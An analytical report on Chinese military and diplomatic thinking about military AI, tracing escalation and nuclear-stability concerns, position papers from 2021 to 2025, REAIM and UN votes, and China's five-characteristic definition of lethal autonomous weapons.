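In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications*, published in July 2019, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association wrote that one of the biggest advantages of AI weapons was how fast they respond. It cited a simulated air battle in 2016 in which a program called Alpha beat a human pilot by reacting, according to the Association, 250 times as fast as a human brain.

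If one side's machines react faster, the other side must let its own machines act without waiting for orders, or lose. Once both have done so, the machines respond to each other, and officers see the results only afterwards. The Association expected hypersonic missiles and massed drones to bring an era of "flash wars", in which fighting between autonomous systems might be "the only way out". It also wrote that human soldiers remained the ultimate decision-makers, and that the hardest technical problem was making sure they could take over at any time. But an army that waits for a human decision may lose the speed it bought the weapons for. The Association recognized the need for both speed and human control but did not explain how to achieve them together.

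Much of the Association's account came from foreign sources, as CAICT's clause about an arms race probably did. A footnote traces "flash wars" to an article for the European Council on Foreign Relations. The Association quoted Stephen Hawking on the idea of an AI arms race and Kenneth Payne of King's College London on the difficulty of arms control. Because the Association works under Foreign Ministry supervision, its paper is good evidence of which foreign ideas a body close to the diplomats found worth repeating, but weaker evidence of what the ministry itself had concluded.

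At the end of the paper, the Association wanted a definition of autonomous weapons that would make clear how mines, drones and missiles differ in their autonomy. It asked whether commanders should have to activate a machine because it can respond faster than a person, how anyone would know that an attack was imminent, who would answer for unlawful killing, and whether soldiers should treat war robots humanely. In the meantime, it suggested self-restraint and confidence-building measures.

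Many Chinese military writers have since written about the problem of speed. Bresnick reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare, most of them by people in the PLA or the defence industry. Almost every article that discussed escalation (the growth of a conflict into a larger or more violent one) concluded that AI would make escalation harder to control. Scholars at the National University of Defense Technology expected AI to make crises more uncertain, both when they break out and as they grow. Others feared that states would rush to field systems before testing them properly, or that autonomous weapons would push both sides towards "infinite escalation". In a separate study of 58 articles, CSET also found that miscalculation or escalation was among the experts' most common worries.

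These fears conflict with older PLA doctrine. Bresnick describes Chinese military theory, most of it written before AI became important, which holds that China can control a crisis and gain from it. Guidance from 2013 treated measured escalation as a useful way to reach political goals. An officer who accepts that theory needs to know how far a confrontation will go before he starts one, and he can't know that if his weapons act unpredictably. Bresnick saw no sign in 2024 that the leadership had changed its approach, and he doesn't treat the articles as official guidance.

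Recent fighting supports the first part of this argument, that AI can help commanders strike quickly. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, points to the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which killed many of the country's top leaders in the first hours, as a demonstration of AI's growing role in military operations. AI helps armies process large volumes of data and choose targets quickly. But the attackers wanted a fast war, so the case doesn't support the claim that AI will draw unwilling commanders into one.

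### Finding missiles and raising false alarms

A nuclear-armed state deters attack if it can still retaliate after being struck first, which is called second-strike capability. Jiang argues that the resulting stability depends on some uncertainty about where the weapons are. AI can reduce that uncertainty by combining satellite and drone data to pick out missile launchers. Cai thinks China and Russia have the most to lose because they rely mainly on long-range missiles that move around on land.

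Chinese analysts in Yuan's survey fear that the United States could find China's launchers and submarines, destroy many of them with nuclear or conventional weapons, and use better missile defences to stop the rest. In peacetime, a Chinese government that believed this would build more missiles and hide them better, which would alarm Washington and lead to an arms race. In a crisis, the Chinese government might feel it had to fire its missiles before it lost them, which would start a war. Qi calls this the "use it or lose it" dilemma.

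A war could turn nuclear even if nobody intended a nuclear attack. Cai observes that leaders more readily threaten to use conventional weapons than nuclear ones. If AI makes conventional weapons accurate enough to destroy missile silos, a threat to use them also puts the target's nuclear force at risk. Cai argues that the target might then use nuclear weapons to avoid being disarmed, to respond to a partly successful attack, or by accident. Jiang described a similar concern as "cross-domain entanglement" in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2026).

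Chinese experts disagree about whether AI can find and destroy these forces. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, surveyed their debate in 2025. Its survey includes a 2021 commentary in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, which warned that drone swarms could get through air defences and attack China's means of retaliation. Sceptics writing in a Chinese international relations journal in 2020 had already raised practical objections to this sort of claim. They argued that drones with conventional explosives cannot destroy a reinforced silo and have a shorter range than ballistic missiles. They added that mountains hide mobile launchers, and that no navy could deploy enough underwater drones to search the oceans for submarines.

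Even if the sceptics are right about the weapons, fear of losing the missiles would be enough to start a build-up. Horowitz (2026), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that confidence is the central factor, and that the surer a state is that it could retaliate, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. He also stresses that any forecast is uncertain at this stage. If he is correct, China's doubts about its own missiles matter more than the exact performance of American software.

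AI could also change how a government learns that it is under attack. Some Chinese experts in the Jamestown survey want AI to screen radar and satellite data, reject false alarms and suggest responses. This would give leaders more time to think, whereas the usual complaint is that AI leaves them less. Others answer that there is too little good data on nuclear warning to train a reliable system. An enemy could also feed the system misleading information, or use AI to fake a video of a leader giving orders.

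Saalman noticed that Chinese planners worry about missing a real attack, which gives them reason to automate their warning systems. This bias makes false alarms more likely, because a system tuned to miss nothing will sometimes report an attack that is not happening. In 2019 she found little or no discussion in Chinese technical writing of keeping a human in the decision process, so the strategists who worried about losing control were evidently not the people designing the equipment. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, but a human who believes a false alarm can still order a launch. These risks remain conjecture, since no nuclear-armed state has yet fought a war in which AI warned it of a nuclear attack.

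### Weapons in other hands

Jiang expected military AI to spread faster than the major powers planned, because anyone who recovers a drone that has crashed or been shot down can study its parts. He feared that terrorists would obtain armed drones this way, and thought it remotely possible that one could carry a small nuclear weapon. The PLA scholar who favoured something like arms control at the closed Beijing roundtable in 2018 raised the same problem, telling Allen that AI was cheap, easy to pass on and hard to monitor.

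The spread of military AI could lead states as well as terrorists to start a war. Cai argues that a weak country has more reason to attack with AI or cyber weapons, because its stronger opponent relies more on computer networks and has more to lose. She considers autonomous weapons fairly controllable when rational governments have them, but uncontrollable when terrorists do. Some Chinese analysts in the Jamestown survey worry that a third party could use AI to break into nuclear systems and set two nuclear powers against each other. That would require a long chain of events, in which the intruder gets in and stays hidden, and the victim then blames the wrong country and acts before discovering the mistake.

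Jiang's examples of how these weapons spread are accidents and captures, but governments also sell them. Kania (2020) argued that Chinese arms sales were speeding up the spread. According to CNAS, the Chinese company Ziyan had sold the United Arab Emirates its Blowfish A2, a small armed drone that Ziyan advertised as able to carry out targeted strikes autonomously. Chinese officials who fear this spread could start by restricting export licences, which requires no agreement with Washington.

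### Fear of falling behind

The last source of instability Cai describes is governments' fear that a rival will overtake them in AI, write the rules first, and push them out of the ranks of the great powers. Each then pursues an advantage, and the others see its progress as a threat. This is close to a security dilemma, in which one state arms because another's defensive preparations look threatening. Qi thinks the Chinese-American case is worse, because both countries want to change the balance in their own favour as well as protect themselves. He says they could "win the race but lose security".

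Evidence of the fear itself comes from *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), by Jinghan Zeng of Lancaster University. Zeng searched CNKI, China's largest academic database, for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. He found 140 published between 1988 and 2022, totalling more than 800,000 characters. Officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics wrote most of them. Zeng reviewed each article, then used software to count words and see which ones appeared next to "USA".

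He counted what the articles mention but did not code them by opinion, so his study cannot show what percentage of the authors feared a war or wanted a race. Ninety of the 140 articles, or 64%, mention the United States, and its name appears more often than those of all other countries combined. The authors treat the United States as both a rival and a model. They admire American plans, copy American terms, and write more about catching up than about overtaking. Some also place China behind Russia and Israel in the practical use of military AI.

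The timing supports Cai's argument. Chinese authors wrote little on the subject until 2015. Interest grew after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy in late 2014, which Chinese readers took as a plan to widen America's lead with AI. It grew again after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University wrote that year that China could still catch up after delays in mechanised and information-based warfare, but not in AI: "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up". An officer who believes this will see delay as more dangerous than fielding an unreliable weapon.

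Zeng reads the articles as overwhelmingly urging China to act quickly. His search probably exaggerates the agreement, because people who write about military AI tend to believe in it, as he acknowledges, and a title search misses work that uses other words. For example, it would have missed a 2019 article in Yuan's survey whose title warns that AI may increase the risk of nuclear war, because the title lacks the word "military". Zeng's sample is therefore better evidence that Chinese military writers are enthusiastic than that few of them are worried.

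Some analysts cited in the sample question whether countries should hurry to adopt military AI. Li Hao and Du Yanbo argued in 2022 that reforms based on a vague idea of AI and "maximized imagination" could harm the PLA's modernisation. They expected hasty adoption to bring inefficiency and confusion. In 2019, Jiang thought people had probably exaggerated AI's effect on strategy, and that human intentions would still decide wars. Fu Ying, whom the Association quotes, warned that countries without a full understanding of military AI might build a new Maginot Line, the costly French fortifications that failed to stop Germany in 1940. These objections weaken the case for a race, because a country loses less by waiting if AI brings less advantage than its supporters promise.

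Others see no way to stop the spread of military AI. Zeng Yi, a senior executive at China's third largest defence company, told a Beijing security forum in October 2018 that growing military use of AI was "inevitable". He predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025 and that nobody would fight on future battlefields. His company sells weapons, so he had an interest in the prediction. The Association, which had no such interest, reached a similar position. It compared military AI to electricity, which no country could be banned from using, and expected an "algorithm race" among the leading powers. It thought relations between today's powers were too poor for an agreement to control algorithms, even though the United States and the Soviet Union had eventually agreed to limit their missiles.

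Jiang was more hopeful about the long run. He expected that no state could monopolise the technology and that states would race until they all had an interest in stopping its spread. He wanted experts to start preparing the rules early. Scholars who fear a race can still recommend joining it. *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (Ding and Jiang, 2025) urges China both to strengthen its ability to fight with AI and to promote an international code of conduct. China can start the build-up immediately on its own, but the code needs US consent, and US officials would see the build-up well before the code was finished.

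## What does the Chinese government ask of other states in its papers on military AI?

On 13 December 2021 Li Song, China's arms control ambassador to the UN, presented a paper on regulating military AI to members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is the main UN forum for talks on autonomous weapons, and it decides by consensus. According to *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA, this was China's first position paper on the subject.

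The Chinese foreign ministry's 2021 position paper on regulating military applications of AI has fewer than 1,000 words, under eight headings that run from strategic security to international cooperation. The ministry hoped that regulation would build trust, protect strategic stability and prevent an arms race. The paper does not define its main terms, set dates or propose a way to deal with violations. China presented it at a meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but the English text does not contain the words "autonomous" or "nuclear".

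### The demands of 2021

The ministry asks countries, "especially major countries", to refrain from seeking absolute military advantage. It does not explain how large a lead would be "absolute", and a smaller advantage remains acceptable. The request concerns a government's aims, which other governments can't observe, so any government that buys AI weapons can say it only wants to keep up. In practice the request applies mainly to the strongest military power, which in 2021 was the United States.

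The ministry is firmest about war, ruling out any use of military AI to start one or to "pursue hegemony". The rule against starting a war adds little because the UN Charter already forbids aggression with any weapon, though other states would certainly notice a war. China often accuses the United States of "hegemony", and there is no neutral test for it. In the same sentence, the ministry assumes that countries will keep developing advanced weapons for legitimate defence.

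The ministry asks that new weapons comply with international humanitarian law, the existing rules that protect civilians and limit how armies fight. Investigators can sometimes establish a breach of those rules after an attack. The ministry also asks countries to observe "national or regional ethical norms", which lets each government apply its own.

The demand for human control comes closest to an arms control rule. Relevant weapon systems "must be under human control", but the requirement that people be able to suspend them at any time is weaker, since only "efforts must be made" to ensure it. If an army sends out a drone that can pick its own targets and the enemy jams its radio link, the operator can no longer stop it. The army could still argue that it had made the effort, because it had installed a stop command.

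The ministry also did not say what control requires before that point, such as whether a person must approve each shot or could simply choose an area and let the drone find and attack targets there. It did not explain which systems are "relevant" either. An outside observer could hardly identify a breach, since a remotely controlled drone can look exactly like one acting alone. Engineers could demonstrate that a stop command works, but no one could demonstrate compliance with the ban on seeking absolute advantage.

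Human responsibility, unlike control, concerns who answers for an attack afterwards. The ministry wants countries to treat humans as ultimately responsible, set up a mechanism for accountability and train operators. These are duties of care, and a government could show it had met them by publishing its rules, though the ministry did not ask for publication. If a weapon killed civilians unlawfully and the government blamed the software and punished nobody, other states would have good grounds to call that a breach.

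The ministry also asks for "tiered and categorized regulation", which means sorting systems by risk and regulating the dangerous ones more strictly. Each country would draw up its own tiers. The ministry did not give an example of a system for the highest tier or propose that countries give up the most dangerous systems. It also asks states to avoid the premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences, a related request that addresses the fear that armies will field weapons before testing them. In both cases the ministry is asking governments to take care, and usually only an accident would reveal that a government had failed to do so.

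The ministry asks countries to study the risks of proliferation, the spread of weapons to new owners, and to take "necessary measures" to reduce those risks. Each government decides what is necessary. The ministry could have been more specific, because exports are easier to observe than software. For example, it could have asked states not to sell armed drones that choose their own targets, which would have affected Chinese companies such as Ziyan.

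The ministry also made even weaker requests, asking countries to show more "self-restraint" in research and development and to restrict "the military use of AI data". It did not explain the second phrase, which might refer to civilian data that armies use to train targeting software, or to military data that they should protect better.

Finally, the ministry wants countries to work towards a "universal international regime" for military AI. This is an aspiration, and a state could breach it only by refusing to talk, if at all. The ministry said the process should be open, inclusive and based on broad consensus, but did not say what the regime would prohibit. It did not mention the United Nations in the paper, although Chinese diplomats have since made the UN's role one of their main demands.

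### From weapons to ethics

The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* followed in November 2022. It mentions only one request from the 2021 paper, that states observe ethical norms. Its recommendations cover AI in general, and none concerns weapons or war.

These requests are more practical than those of 2021 because they specify what governments should require of AI developers. China wants developers to build ethics into the whole process, review how they collect data, check for bias, and gradually make their systems verifiable, traceable and predictable. It also asks governments to set up early warning systems for ethical risks and to plan for emergencies and compensation. An inspector could check for much of this. The comparable passages on weapons had no such detail, perhaps because armies are more secretive than software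 companies and the Foreign Ministry has no authority over the PLA.

The government's demands became broader in 2022. The ministry had wanted human control over relevant weapons in 2021, but the government now wanted all AI to remain "always under the control of humans". It also called for an international agreement on AI ethics that would respect the "principles and practices" of different countries, so a state could sign it and change very little at home. The government also complained about "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' technological development, a theme that gets more space in later papers.

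The proposal that major countries be prudent and responsible with military AI appears in the 2025 white paper, which cites the 2021 position paper and Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 as its sources. Each government again judges for itself whether it is being careful enough, so Xi's backing made the demand more important in Chinese politics but no easier to enforce.

The government's action plan of July 2025 is mainly about civilian AI, including infrastructure, data, technical standards and safety. That summer China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which was founded in Shanghai a year later. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, listed what China had done since the Initiative: a UN resolution on helping countries build up their AI capacity, an action plan on the same subject, an initiative for cooperation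 on AI applications, and the new organisation. He offered developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars. He asked again that AI remain under human control, but none of the four proposals in his speech concerned weapons.

### What changed in the 2025 white paper

The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) returned to military AI. Its section on the subject is only a few paragraphs long but carries more authority than the 2021 paper. The table compares the 2021 paper's demands with those in the later texts.

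| Demand in 2021 | Ethics paper, November 2022 | White paper's section on military AI, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No pursuit of absolute military advantage | Absent | Absent |
| No use of AI to start a war or pursue hegemony | Absent | Absent |
| Human control of weapons | Extended to all AI | Kept, "to prevent unauthorized actions" |
| Ability to suspend a weapon at any time | Absent | Absent |
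| Human responsibility | Rules on accountability for AI ethics | Kept |
| Tiered regulation | Kept, for all AI | Absent |
| Measures against proliferation | Absent | Presented as something China does |
| A universal regime | An agreement on AI ethics | Kept, with the UN at the centre |

The most important omission is the ability to suspend a weapon, because it was the only technical requirement in the 2021 paper. China has not necessarily withdrawn it, since the office cites the 2021 paper as part of China's position and a short section in a long document has to leave things out. But a diplomat who wanted to hold China to the requirement would now have to rely on the older, less authoritative text.

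The office added that human beings rather than weapons should decide the outcome of a war. Mao Zedong made a similar claim in 1938, when he wrote that people, not things, are decisive in war. The office's rule is hard to apply to AI because an army could have a human commander, use thousands of autonomous drones, and still claim that people had decided the result.

In 2021 the ministry mostly listed what "countries need to" do, whereas in 2025 the office mostly wrote about what China believes, supports and does. The office says China is already taking measures against proliferation and teaching its soldiers about the ethics of military AI, and it pledges that China will not join an AI arms race. With these statements, China asks less of other states and gives them claims to compare with its conduct.

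The white paper also refers to absolute advantage in its opening chapter, where it accuses "a certain country" of seeking "absolute strategic superiority", expanding its arsenal, withdrawing from international agreements and placing intermediate-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific region. The description can only fit the United States, which the white paper names in a passage comparing defence budgets. The section on military AI accuses no country, but a reader who takes the two chapters together can conclude that the United States would be to blame for an AI arms race and has the main duty of restraint.

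China's position has hardened most clearly in its insistence on the UN. The office wants the UN to play a "pivotal role" in governing outer space, cyberspace and AI, with more say for developing countries. It rejects "discriminatory and exclusive" rules written by "certain country blocs", which in its view cannot replace norms that all states accept. This demand serves China's interests, because China has a veto in the Security Council and many supporters in the General Assembly. Many smaller states want the same thing because they are left out when a few powers write the rules elsewhere.

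In the white paper, China asks for more on outer space than on military AI. The office calls a legally binding treaty the "fundamental solution" to an arms race in space, and China and Russia submitted a draft treaty on space weapons in 2008 and revised it in 2014. For cyberspace, the office encourages new legal instruments when conditions permit. For military AI as a whole, it asks only for a mechanism and a framework based on broad consensus, and it attaches no draft. AI is harder to define than a weapon in orbit, which may be one reason for the difference. Another may be that the office also describes military AI as part of China's own modernisation.

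### The summits on responsible military AI

China has had several chances to endorse rules that resemble its own. Since 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea have led a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. Each produced a text that is not legally binding. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, sets out the record of the two powers:

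| Summit | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* describes the 2023 text as modest. The Seoul text was more detailed. It called for stopping AI from helping terrorists and others obtain weapons of mass destruction and, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), for humans to make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons. China sent a delegation led by Ma Shengkun, a deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, but did not endorse the text.

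The ministry gave no reason for the refusal. According to Fox News, its spokesperson, Mao Ning, told reporters that the delegation had explained China's principles, and she referred them to Xi's Initiative. The party newspaper Global Times complained that foreign media had "hyped" the refusal, and quoted her as saying that China wants an open and just mechanism.

The nuclear clause may be one reason China did not endorse the Seoul summit text, but it can't fully explain the decision. Two months after the summit, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. The 2026 summit text omitted the nuclear demand, as RSIS points out, yet China again did not endorse it.

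Much of the 2026 text should have been easy for China to accept. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training for operators. China had asked for human responsibility and training in 2021. Governments would also share information about their national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security", so they could have withheld anything secret.

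The summit's purpose may have mattered more to China than any single principle. The new document builds on the texts of 2023 and 2024, and REAIM (2026) presents it as a step towards putting their principles into practice. By endorsing it, China would have endorsed a process that included the blueprint it had refused. China may also have been reluctant to move from general principles to practical steps in a forum it did not lead.

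The Chinese objection to "exclusive" rules has some basis. Because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the hosts did not invite it to Seoul, so the summit was not universal. But nearly 100 countries took part, and China had been willing to endorse the text of the first summit. Timing partly explains that willingness. The General Assembly took up the subject only in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office. Before then, China could not point to a General Assembly process as the better alternative.

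The summits have since lost support from other countries too. Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed its declaration at first, compared with more than 60 for the Seoul text. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) now lists 45 signatories, including Pakistan, a close partner of China. The United States is not on the list either, so China's decision not to sign did it little diplomatic harm.

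### Votes at the United Nations

China has been more cooperative in the General Assembly, with one exception. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the first resolution on military AI there in autumn 2024, soon after the Seoul summit. It lists the risks of an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation and the spread of weapons to terrorists and other groups. Chinese scholars have expressed similar fears. States were to address these risks from humanitarian, legal, technical and ethical perspectives.

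The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) by 165 votes to 2, with six abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Russia and North Korea voted against. China neither opposed the draft nor abstained. The full Assembly adopted the resolution that December by 159 votes to 2, with five abstentions, according to the resolution's UN record.

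In April 2025, China submitted its views under the resolution. In that submission, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) again asked all parties to seek consensus through dialogue. China's participation supports the idea that the forum matters to Beijing, since the same two sponsors had just failed to win its endorsement in Seoul. But the resolution also asked for less than the blueprint did, so China's vote can't show whether it cared more about the forum or the content.

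A second resolution on military AI passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. China was not among the five opponents, but the United States was, although it had not opposed the 2024 text. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) noted the US opposition after the committee vote. The resolution called for three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026.

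The exception concerns nuclear weapons. Also in December 2025, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the nine included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the text or abstained. China did not oppose it, so it must have abstained.

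This does not necessarily contradict what Xi had agreed with Biden a year earlier, because the two texts differ in scope. Their agreement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the resolution covers whole systems, which can include the sensors and software that warn of an attack and pass on orders. China wrote in its 2025 white paper that it was improving its early warning and its command and control. One inference from these texts is that China may sincerely want a human to make the final decision but refuse to let the Assembly set conditions for everything that leads up to it. A simpler possibility is that China, like the other nuclear powers, does not want the Assembly to regulate its arsenal at all.

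### The position in autumn 2026

On 16 September 2026 the defence minister, Dong Jun, opened the Xiangshan Forum, an annual security conference in Beijing. Channel NewsAsia's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026) reported that delegates came from nearly 100 countries and regions. Dong urged governments to improve their analysis of AI risks, share knowledge, and create rules and control mechanisms, according to the Russian news site Infox, which cited Bloomberg. He also wanted security dialogues on AI, outer space and the deep sea.

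The speech shows that the defence minister, as well as diplomats, is calling for rules. It commits the PLA to little, because the defence minister mainly handles relations with foreign armed forces and does not command the troops. Dong also repeated the familiar theme of "true multilateralism" with the UN at the centre (People's Daily Online, *China's defense minister stresses maintaining stability through multilateralism*, 2026).

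A week later Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, spoke at a Security Council meeting on AI. According to Xinhua, he asked states to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race, and opposed using AI weapons for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians. He also wanted humans always to make the final decision, but did not explain whether he meant the decision to launch each attack or only the decision to go to war. If he meant each attack, this would go further than the 2021 demand that humans be able to suspend a weapon, because a person would have to approve an attack beforehand instead of only being able to stop the weapon after it had started to act.

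Sun Xiaobo, the head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, gave the fullest recent statement in the First Committee on 8 October. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reports that he proposed four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. Differentiated regulation repeats a 2021 demand for tiered rules, which the 2025 white paper left out. Sun also asked states not to use AI to seek absolute military superiority, another 2021 demand that was missing from the white paper's AI section.

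In the part of his speech on nuclear strategy, Sun accused the United States by name of pursuing "absolute strategic superiority" and blamed it for the slow progress of multilateral arms control. A year earlier, the State Council Information Office had attributed the same ambition to "a certain country". Sun was blunter, perhaps partly because a diplomat can speak more sharply in a debate than the government can in a white paper. He did not name the United States when discussing AI.

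Sun opposed "small circle" governance alliances, according to Xinhua's account of the speech, and supported a role for the UN. He also referred to a new Chinese position paper on governing cyberspace, China News Service reports, which defends each country's right to choose its own path in AI. Sun announced that China would again submit a resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful use of science and technology. By 4 December, the General Assembly had adopted it with a large majority, according to China Radio International's Korean service. The resolution is about access to technology, and the Foreign Ministry used the result to criticise countries that put up technological barriers.

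## Which autonomous weapons does China say should be banned?

In its general papers on military AI, China asks governments to be careful but doesn't name any weapon they should give up. In the CCW talks on lethal autonomous weapons, Chinese diplomats have called for a ban and listed five characteristics of the weapons it would cover, though hardly any weapon would have all five.

A state can support a ban on autonomous weapons and still keep all of its own if it defines the term narrowly enough. The United States defines it broadly, in a Pentagon directive, as a weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, calls this the most commonly cited definition but adds that none is universally accepted.

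### The ban proposal of April 2018

In 2016 the members of the CCW set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which any interested state can join. That December, *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016) urged states to agree on a definition and supported a legally binding protocol (a treaty attached to the convention), modeled on the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers.

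The group met in Geneva from 9 to 13 April 2018. Shortly before the session ended, China submitted a new paper setting out the five characteristics. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that this paper no longer supported a binding protocol and recommended only "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". But on the last day, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to "negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The call for a ban therefore comes from the delegation's statement rather than the paper that contains the definition.

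When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of activist groups, asked what the ban would cover, the Chinese delegation said it supported banning use, but not development or production. Wareham (2018) recorded the answer for the campaign in *Report on Activities*. Under such a ban, an army could build, test and store the weapons, and other states would have to trust it not to use them in a war. On the day of the announcement, according to Kania, the Chinese air force published details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms. A ban on use alone would have allowed this competition.

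The campaign nevertheless added China to its list of countries calling for a ban, which grew to 26 that week. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected negotiations on new law, so China was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council on the list. But the campaign wanted to ban systems that identify, select and attack targets without meaningful human control, while China's five characteristics describe a much rarer kind of weapon.

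### Five characteristics, all required

The 2018 paper describes a lethal autonomous weapon as follows:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries a large enough payload, or explosive charge, to kill.
- **Autonomy:** there is no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- **Impossibility of termination:** once the device has started, there is no way to stop it.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
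- **Evolution:** it learns by itself from its environment and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

China was describing one kind of weapon with five features, so the natural reading is that a weapon must have all five. Kania reads the list this way. She argues that China's standard would not cover a weapon with even limited human involvement if it could tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, or a weapon with a fail-safe for shutting it down after a malfunction.

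Two of the characteristics are also hard to apply. The definition of autonomy covers the "entire process" of a task, but someone has to choose the mission and launch the weapon. If those steps are part of the task, no weapon could qualify. The definition of evolution depends on what people expected, and China did not explain whose expectations count. A drone's new tactics might surprise the officer who launched it but not the engineer who designed it to learn.

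Recent AI systems make it even harder to say what counts as learning. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online forum post, raises the question of how the test would apply to a system that keeps external notes or picks up a task from a few examples. Such a system can change its behavior while its underlying model stays the same. A strict reading of "evolution" would exclude it, while a loose one would include much ordinary software.

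### What changed in 2022

China wrote its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) for the expert group's July 2022 session and issued it on 9 August. The paper proposes dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. It repeats the five characteristics in almost the same words, but now uses them to identify only the unacceptable weapons.

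| Question | April 2018 | July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What do the five characteristics describe? | Lethal autonomous weapons in general | Unacceptable autonomous weapons |
| Must a weapon have all five? | Yes, on the natural reading | Yes, for the proposed ban |
| What would states ban? | Use only, according to the delegation | "Such weapons systems", with no mention of use alone |
| What about other autonomous weapons? | They fall outside the definition | They are acceptable if they meet certain conditions |
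| Who regulates those? | Not specified | Each country decides for itself |

The new structure brought more weapons into the talks without widening the ban. Under China's 2018 definition, a weapon that lacked even one of the five characteristics was not a lethal autonomous weapon, so China could argue that the talks should not cover it. In 2022 China described the subject more broadly, as autonomous platforms with a lethal payload, and accepted that states should regulate the ones they keep.

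An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control. People must be able to suspend it at any time, which was not a firm condition in the 2021 position paper. The weapon must also comply with the basic principles of international humanitarian law, which require armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions.

It is less clear whether China also dropped its exception for development and production. The 2022 paper suggests that states "could consider" a legal instrument to prohibit the unacceptable weapons, again on the model of the blinding laser protocol. That protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not their development or production. A ban that followed it closely could therefore keep China's 2018 position and add only a rule against transfers.

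China also left the list open by writing that the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon "should include but not limited to" the five. The paper proposes a ban only for weapons with all five characteristics, so requiring a sixth would narrow the ban further, although the phrase could also mean that other weapons might be unacceptable for other reasons. China encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, which suggests that it recognised how vague those two characteristics were.

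### Three weapons put to the test

The table applies the 2022 test to three hypothetical weapons. The first is an armed drone that a pilot flies remotely. The second is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. This one chooses its own target, but an operator can recall it. The third is a weapon that nobody can stop after launch and that changes its behaviour as it learns.

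| Characteristic | Remotely piloted drone | Recallable loitering munition | Unstoppable, self-changing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy throughout the task | No, the pilot flies it and fires | Probably not, since the operator keeps some control | Yes, if nobody controls it after launch |
| No way to terminate | No | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No, the pilot selects targets | No, if it attacks only certain targets, such as radars | Only if it attacks regardless of target |
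| Evolution beyond expectations | No | No, if its software stays the same in flight | Yes, if the changes go beyond what people expected |
| **Would the ban apply?** | **No** | **No** | **Only if it also kills indiscriminately** |

The drone would not count as autonomous under either definition. The loitering munition would be an autonomous weapon under the American definition, because it selects and attacks a target without further help. Under the Chinese test, it has perhaps one of the five characteristics, or two if an operator who could intervene but never does counts as absent. It would be an acceptable weapon as long as its use followed the laws of war and the operator could always call it off.

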